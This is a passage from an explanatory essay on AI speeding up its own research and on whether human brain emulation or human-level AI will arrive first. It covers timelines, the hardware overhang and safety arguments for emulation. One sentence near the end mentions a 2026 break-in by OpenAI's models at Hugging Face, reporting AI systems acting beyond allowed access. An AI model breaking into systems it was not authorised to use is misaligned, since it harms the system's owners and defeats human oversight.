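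In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The estimate happens to match the twelvefold gain in the calculation, but the newer models also score higher on the index, which raises the requirement. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because making individuals faster does not speed up a whole company as much.

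Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, gives another explanation for the gap between a twelvefold gain and a twofold one. AI assistance speeds up research work but does not directly supply chips or data, and researchers find the easiest ideas first. To double overall progress, AI must therefore have far more than doubled the speed of research work. Linch takes this as a sign of how powerful AI assistance already is. But it also implies that a very large increase in research labour has produced a fairly modest increase in progress, as people who expect bottlenecks would predict.

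METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion. In interviews, staff said that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant. In McCandlish's summary, AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but the pace could by default increase further.

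Others expect the same within a few years. On 28 September, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark and others published a paper whose tentative extrapolations suggested that AI could automate months-long research projects by the middle of 2028. Clark went further in October, when he declared that the singularity had begun. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, said after METR's report that he had been seriously wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute was less definite on 30 November. Its *Technical primer* describes a potential feedback loop in which people still set the priorities and judge the results, and says there are reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up.

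Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow (Chalmers's correlation obstacle), because the loop needs only the abilities that help improve algorithms. AI systems learn fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and much of mathematics, and the tests behind METR's estimate are mostly of this type. During an explosion in these abilities, judgement, taste and practical skill might keep improving at their old pace, at least until a very capable narrow system found a better way for AI to learn everything else. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is the more likely kind in the near future.

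In a July note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill wrote that the most uncertain part of their model was how much improvements in AI speed up algorithmic progress. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. One way to estimate the size of the speedup would be to look at how much of their research budgets companies spend on running AI systems as researchers, since that spending reflects what the companies think those systems are worth. No company has published that figure. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing going to its own coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, but it did not disclose the share itself.

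## Whether brain emulation or AI comes first, and why the order matters

AI companies already use AI systems to speed up their research, while nobody has a validated emulation of even a worm. A human emulation could still trigger the singularity if AI progress stalled or governments halted it, or if emulation turned out to be easier than it looks. Some people think the world would be safer if emulation came first.

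### When a human emulation might arrive

In his essay for Asimov Press, Schons estimates that the first convincing emulation of a mouse brain could arrive in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and that a human emulation could follow by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Both dates assume that researchers first succeed with an animal such as a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish, which he expects to take three to eight years. He says the human emulation could easily cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer, which would put it between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

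His central cost estimate looks optimistic by his own figures. He estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at today's prices for microscopes and data storage, so his total assumes that those prices will fall substantially.

In May 2026 the Allen Institute described human emulation as "likely a few decades away". This estimate is hardly independent support, because Anton Arkhipov, an investigator at the institute, co-wrote the 2025 survey of the field that Schons led.

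Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, took a more formal approach. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain quantities at random many times and counts how often each result occurs. In Sandberg's model, emulation needs affordable hardware, a way of scanning a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model:

arrival date = the latest of (hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date)

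The model assigns each scenario a level of detail, centred on models of the electrical behaviour inside neurons, and a computing budget between a million and a billion dollars. It then calculates when that budget could buy enough computing power, using a price trend that eventually levels off. It assumes that serious work on scanning begins at a random date within 30 years of 2014 and takes about ten years. The time needed for the neuroscience varies much more widely.

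In a fifth of the 100,000 scenarios, brain emulation never arrived because computers never became good enough. In the rest, the median arrival date was 2064. Emulation arrived before 2053 in a quarter of these successful scenarios and after 2080 in another quarter. It arrived before 2040 in only 2.4 per cent of them.

In *Computing cost floor soon*, Hanson objected that an earlier version of the model, which had a median of 2059, made the cost of computing approach a permanent floor by about 2040. Sandberg later switched to a different set of historical prices, which moved the median by only five years but cut the share of failed scenarios from 51 per cent to 20. So the model is a better guide to when emulation might come than to whether it will. Sandberg wrote that the model mostly combines his own guesses, and that readers should take its predictions "with a great deal of salt".

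Neuroscientists tend to expect a much longer wait. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them. Some specialised in engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain, and the rest came from neuroscience more generally. The median respondent expected an emulated worm around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125.

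Most respondents (70.5 per cent) agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of its connections, but they did not agree on which physical features matter. The median respondent gave about a 40 per cent chance that a preserved brain's structure contains enough information for an emulation.

The respondents' median date for emulating a human brain is about 75 years later than Schons's. People who work on emulation presumably chose it partly because they think it can succeed, so their forecasts probably lean early. The respondents had less reason to be optimistic, but many of them may not have followed the recent fall in the cost of mapping brains. Taking both groups into account, the late 2040s looks more like an early estimate than a middle one.

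### When human-level AI might arrive

Forecasts for AI differ at least as much, partly because forecasters define the target differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews these forecasts for the research organisation RAND. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, across many fields.

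| Forecasters | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Some leaders of AI companies | AGI | About 2027 to 2030 |
| Prediction markets, and models based on trends in computing power | AGI, by various definitions | The 2030s |
| AI researchers, surveyed in 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| The same researchers | Machines have taken over all human labour | 2116 |

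The researchers' answers are not very stable. Between two surveys one year apart, their predicted date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and Sarma and colleagues report that changing the wording can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. The latest survey also predates three years of rapid progress. However, the company leaders have a financial interest in short forecasts, and nobody has a long record of successful predictions about AGI.

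The most optimistic forecast for emulation and the 2047 forecast for AI fall at about the same time, but the 2047 forecast is for AI that can outperform people at every task. An emulation of an average person would not meet that standard, though it would count as human-level AI in the sense used here. To arrive before emulation, an AI system only has to match an average person, which should be possible some years before it can outperform everyone.

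AI also receives far more funding. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo posted online in 2026, estimates that spending specifically on brain emulation is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with hundreds of billions for AI. The memo's author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. The philosopher Brad Saad (2025) calls progress towards detailed emulations "modest" compared with progress in AI, and says they may not be feasible for decades.

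The forecasts for emulation may also depend on AI coming first. If machines outperformed people at every task by 2047, they would have almost 80 years to work on emulation before the neuroscientists' median date.

### How quickly AI could finish the job

The memo also asks how long a human emulation would take if superintelligent AI arrived tomorrow. Software that traces neurons would soon need no human help, and AI systems could design better experiments. But they would still have to wait for tissue to grow, for chemicals to soak into it and for microscopes to photograph it. The main steps are:

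1. **Working out how neurons change.** Researchers or robots grow human neurons in dishes, stimulate them, preserve them and measure the molecules inside. The neurons need one to three months to mature. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, but nobody knows whether a million would be enough.
2. **Testing the method on a mouse.** The team scans at least one whole mouse brain and checks that the emulation behaves properly. Even if each round of building and testing took only two months, this step would probably add several months.
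3. **Scanning a human brain.** The team cuts it into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre, expands each block in a gel, stains it and photographs it. Doing this in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and between 1,000 and 2,000 laboratory workers, or robots that could replace them. Doing it in three months would take four times as many, and the chemistry needs several weeks in any case.

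The team would have to do most of this in order, because the scan destroys the brain. If a molecule nobody had stained for later turned out to matter, the information would be lost. The memo's author gives a very optimistic estimate of about six months in total, with around $10 billion of equipment, but thinks more than a year is more realistic.

Even that seems optimistic. The figure of 16,000 microscopes assumes that engineers can combine a fast type of microscope with a way of preparing tissue that has so far needed a much slower one. A one-year scan with the slower type would need about 900,000 microscopes. Testing would take time too. To find out whether an emulated woman still learned and reasoned normally after a year of her own experience, researchers would have to run her for more than two months, even at five times human speed.

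Instead of measuring neurons in dishes, AI systems might be able to learn their rules by simulating the molecules inside a synapse and seeing how it changes. By the memo's estimate, each simulated measurement now costs at least 1,000 times as much as a real one. Better algorithms could reduce that cost, but they can't make real neurons mature in a day.

Schons is more cautious about how much AI will help. He expects it to speed up some stages enormously, but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps, any of which could fail. The two views could both be right, because Schons is considering AI as it develops over the coming decades, while the memo is about a superintelligence with a very large budget.

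If the superintelligence comes first, however, the singularity will have happened before anyone finishes the emulation. An emulation that arrived soon after human-level AI, but before anything more intelligent, could in principle still contribute, but it would have to compete with AI for chips. By the memo's estimate, the roughly 20,000 chips needed to run one emulated person could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Unless the emulated person could do something that none of those copies could, the company would get more research done by running the copies.

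### What brain research could do for AI

Emulation research could also influence AI development. The Allen Institute lists one possible benefit of the research as AI modelled on the brain, which might learn more efficiently and use less energy. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the same possibility as the main danger.

The essay's argument depends on "partial brain emulations", which are models of some part or aspect of the brain that helps make people intelligent, such as an accurate model of how a single neuron behaves over a long period. Emulating a person takes many such pieces, and some are much harder to get than others, so researchers will have a lot of them long before they can emulate a whole person. If those pieces aren't powerful, the project still has far to go. But if they are, AI developers can use them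 straight away, so a project that solves anywhere between 5 and 95 per cent of the problem would speed up AI without producing an emulation.

According to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, Sandberg and Koene have discussed this worry and thought emulation research might not help AI much, because people can copy a brain without working out its algorithms. The essay partly agrees, and allows that research that only maps the brain's connections may be harmless or even helpful.

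An emulation that can do years of useful work has to learn, and researchers would have to discover the brain's learning rules separately from its wiring. AI developers would probably want to copy those rules more than any other part of the brain, because current AI systems do not keep learning from experience after training. It would therefore be hard to develop the kind of emulation that could trigger a singularity without also advancing AI.

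The memo's author expects that any likely amount of funding for emulation would do very little to speed up AI. The memo lists 20 major innovations in deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's leading AI systems. Neuroscience directly inspired only two of them, the artificial neural network and a type of network for processing images. With help from the AI model Claude, the author roughly estimates that an extra $100 million for emulation would bring human-level AI forward by about a day for each year it is still away.

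That average could include a small chance of a much larger effect. The author also considers a 20 per cent chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a missing idea that speeds up AI by five years, and calls this estimate generous. The expected gain from neuroscience as a whole would then be one year per decade. The past record is weak evidence against such a discovery, since nobody has yet worked out how the brain learns. But the discovery matters less if AI developers are making fast progress without it, as they have been in 2026.

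### Why a later arrival could be more abrupt

Shulman and Sandberg point out that the date of a breakthrough also affects how sudden its consequences are. Their 2010 paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, begins with an argument that Moravec, Solomonoff and Vinge had all made in some form. According to this argument, computing power greater than a human brain's will become cheap within a few decades. Programmers will then probably need no more than two further decades to write human-level software, so human-level AI should arrive before 2060.

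A common objection is that the software will take much longer. Shulman and Sandberg accept that this would delay the singularity, but argue that it would also make it more abrupt, because hardware would keep improving while people worked on the software. Suppose the price of computing halves every two years and a company has enough money to run 1,000 human-level systems today. The same money will run 32,000 if the software arrives in ten years, and about a million if it arrives in twenty. The company could instead run fewer systems at higher speed, as far as the hardware allows.

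AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which, when the software for powerful AI is ready, there are already enough computers to run many such systems. The first powerful system could then be copied into a large population almost immediately. Without an overhang, the first system would need most of the hardware its owners could afford, and the number of copies would grow only as fast as people could build more hardware.

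Sandberg used a model to estimate how many emulations a million dollars would buy when the first one arrived. He chose that amount because a human-level emulation at about that price could start to compete with human workers. When hardware was the last obstacle, a million dollars bought at most one emulation, and sometimes only a thousandth of one. When scanning or neuroscience was the last obstacle, it could buy far more. The results were most concentrated below 1,000, but the top quarter were several billion or more, though Sandberg was unsure how plausible these cases were.

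The last obstacle to emulation also affects how much warning people would get. If it is hardware, small animals will be emulated first, and everyone will be able to see human emulation getting closer as computers improve. But if neuroscience is missing an idea, emulation could arrive suddenly after decades of little apparent progress. Hardware was the last obstacle in 56 per cent of Sandberg's scenarios. Schons now thinks the main difficulty is getting the biological data, so a sudden arrival looks more likely than it did in 2014.

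If a human emulation arrived today, there would still be little hardware to run it on. One of the earlier estimates puts the cost at $64,000 an hour, so a million dollars would run a single emulation for less than 16 hours. By the 2060s, the same money might run a great many emulations.

For AI, the argument is somewhat weaker than it was in 2010. Companies now buy chips to run software that is already useful, so there is no large stock of idle computers that the first successful approach could use. But a much better algorithm could still spread to all of those chips within days. A ban on AI research that let chip production continue would also bring back the original problem, because hardware would keep accumulating until the ban ended.

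### The safety case for emulation first

The main reason for preferring emulations, which Chalmers gave, is that an emulated person would probably start with the same basic values as the original. A world of emulations might then broadly conform to human values, including the bad ones, but people at least understand those. The values of an AI system built by other means might be quite different from anything its developers intended. Chalmers still thought it unrealistic to hold back all other AI research until emulation was ready.

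Schons first became interested in the subject because of a similar hope. He thought AI systems might act more in line with human values if researchers could transfer thought and behaviour from human brains into them. He has since become less certain of this because AI is developing so quickly.

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon argued that a world with emulations would not be stable for long but might help people build safe AI. For example, trusted researchers could be emulated and run as many fast copies, giving them more time to work on the problem before anyone built a superintelligence.

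This plan requires the copies to keep the originals' judgement as well as their knowledge. The memo argues that early emulations probably would not. Patients who have lost large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, so the basic signalling between neurons seems fairly robust. But antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and both lack of sleep and sedatives such as Valium impair memory. If an emulation's rules for learning were slightly wrong, it might seem normal for an hour and then gradually change, much as a person does on a long course of a drug. In the worst case, it would be "effectively drunk or insane".

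*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that builders might make this worse by using machine learning to fill the gaps in their data. The trained parts would do the job of the missing biology but might not work the same way. The result could resemble a person for 30 seconds at a time but drift further from human thinking the longer it ran.

It is also unclear whose values the first emulation would have. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, so the first emulations would probably not be copies of any particular person. There is much more reason to trust an emulation that copies someone whose character other people have known for years.

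### The risks of emulation itself

Even a perfect copy of a decent person could do harm if someone else controlled the computer. Suppose a thief steals the file of an emulated security expert, and she refuses to help him break into a bank. He can restore her from the saved file, with no memory of the earlier attempts, and try a different lie as often as he likes. He can also threaten her, or edit her brain until she agrees. Her values make this harder, but he needs to succeed only once and can then copy the version of her that cooperated.

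In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) thought that much would depend on computer security. If owners can keep control of their computers, emulation looks comparatively safe, and making the technology open to everyone should make it safer still. If attackers can easily steal computing time, emulation is more likely to upset the balance of power between countries, and openness may add to the danger. They leaned towards the hopeful view and favoured open research. The break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face in 2026 is some evidence for the more pessimistic view.

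They also thought emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. This is the overhang argument again, and it is in tension with the worry about spill-over. More money for emulation research might bring emulations while hardware was still scarce, or it might only help AI developers. By the same reasoning, even helping AI developers would not be wholly bad, because, as Carboncopies points out, a dangerous AI system may be more manageable if people face it earlier.

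A race would make most of these risks worse. Builders must run an emulation for a long time to check whether it learns and reasons normally. A government that believed a rival was a few months behind would be tempted to skip those checks, start copying the emulation at once and edit the copies for obedience. The human values an emulation starts with would offer little protection against this.

### Whether anyone could change the order

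The memo's author thinks that early spending on emulation could matter for safety mainly if governments agreed to stop AI development at about the human level and used the pause to build emulations. AI systems would be available to help, so the work might take T = 12 months. If the agreement has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, and earlier spending brings the emulation forward by Δ months, the spending makes the difference only when the agreement lasts long enough for the faster project but not for the slower one. The chance of that is roughly:

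h × Δ × e^(−hT)

The author estimates that spending $100 million beforehand would save about 0.3 months. The formula gives a chance of at most about 0.9 per cent, when h is one in twelve. If the agreement is more stable, emulations arrive in time without the spending, and if it is less stable, they probably arrive too late even with it. The author also gives only about a 1 per cent chance that emulations would be useful and governments would agree to such a pause. These numbers are guesses, but the chance would stay small even if the spending saved several times as much time.

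A pause that began well before human-level AI would leave emulation researchers without that help. By Schons's estimate, they would need at least two decades, so governments would have to enforce the pause for longer than most of them stay in office. If chip companies kept improving their products during the pause, a large surplus of hardware would be available to the first emulations, and the gradual start that Eckersley and Sandberg hoped for would not happen.
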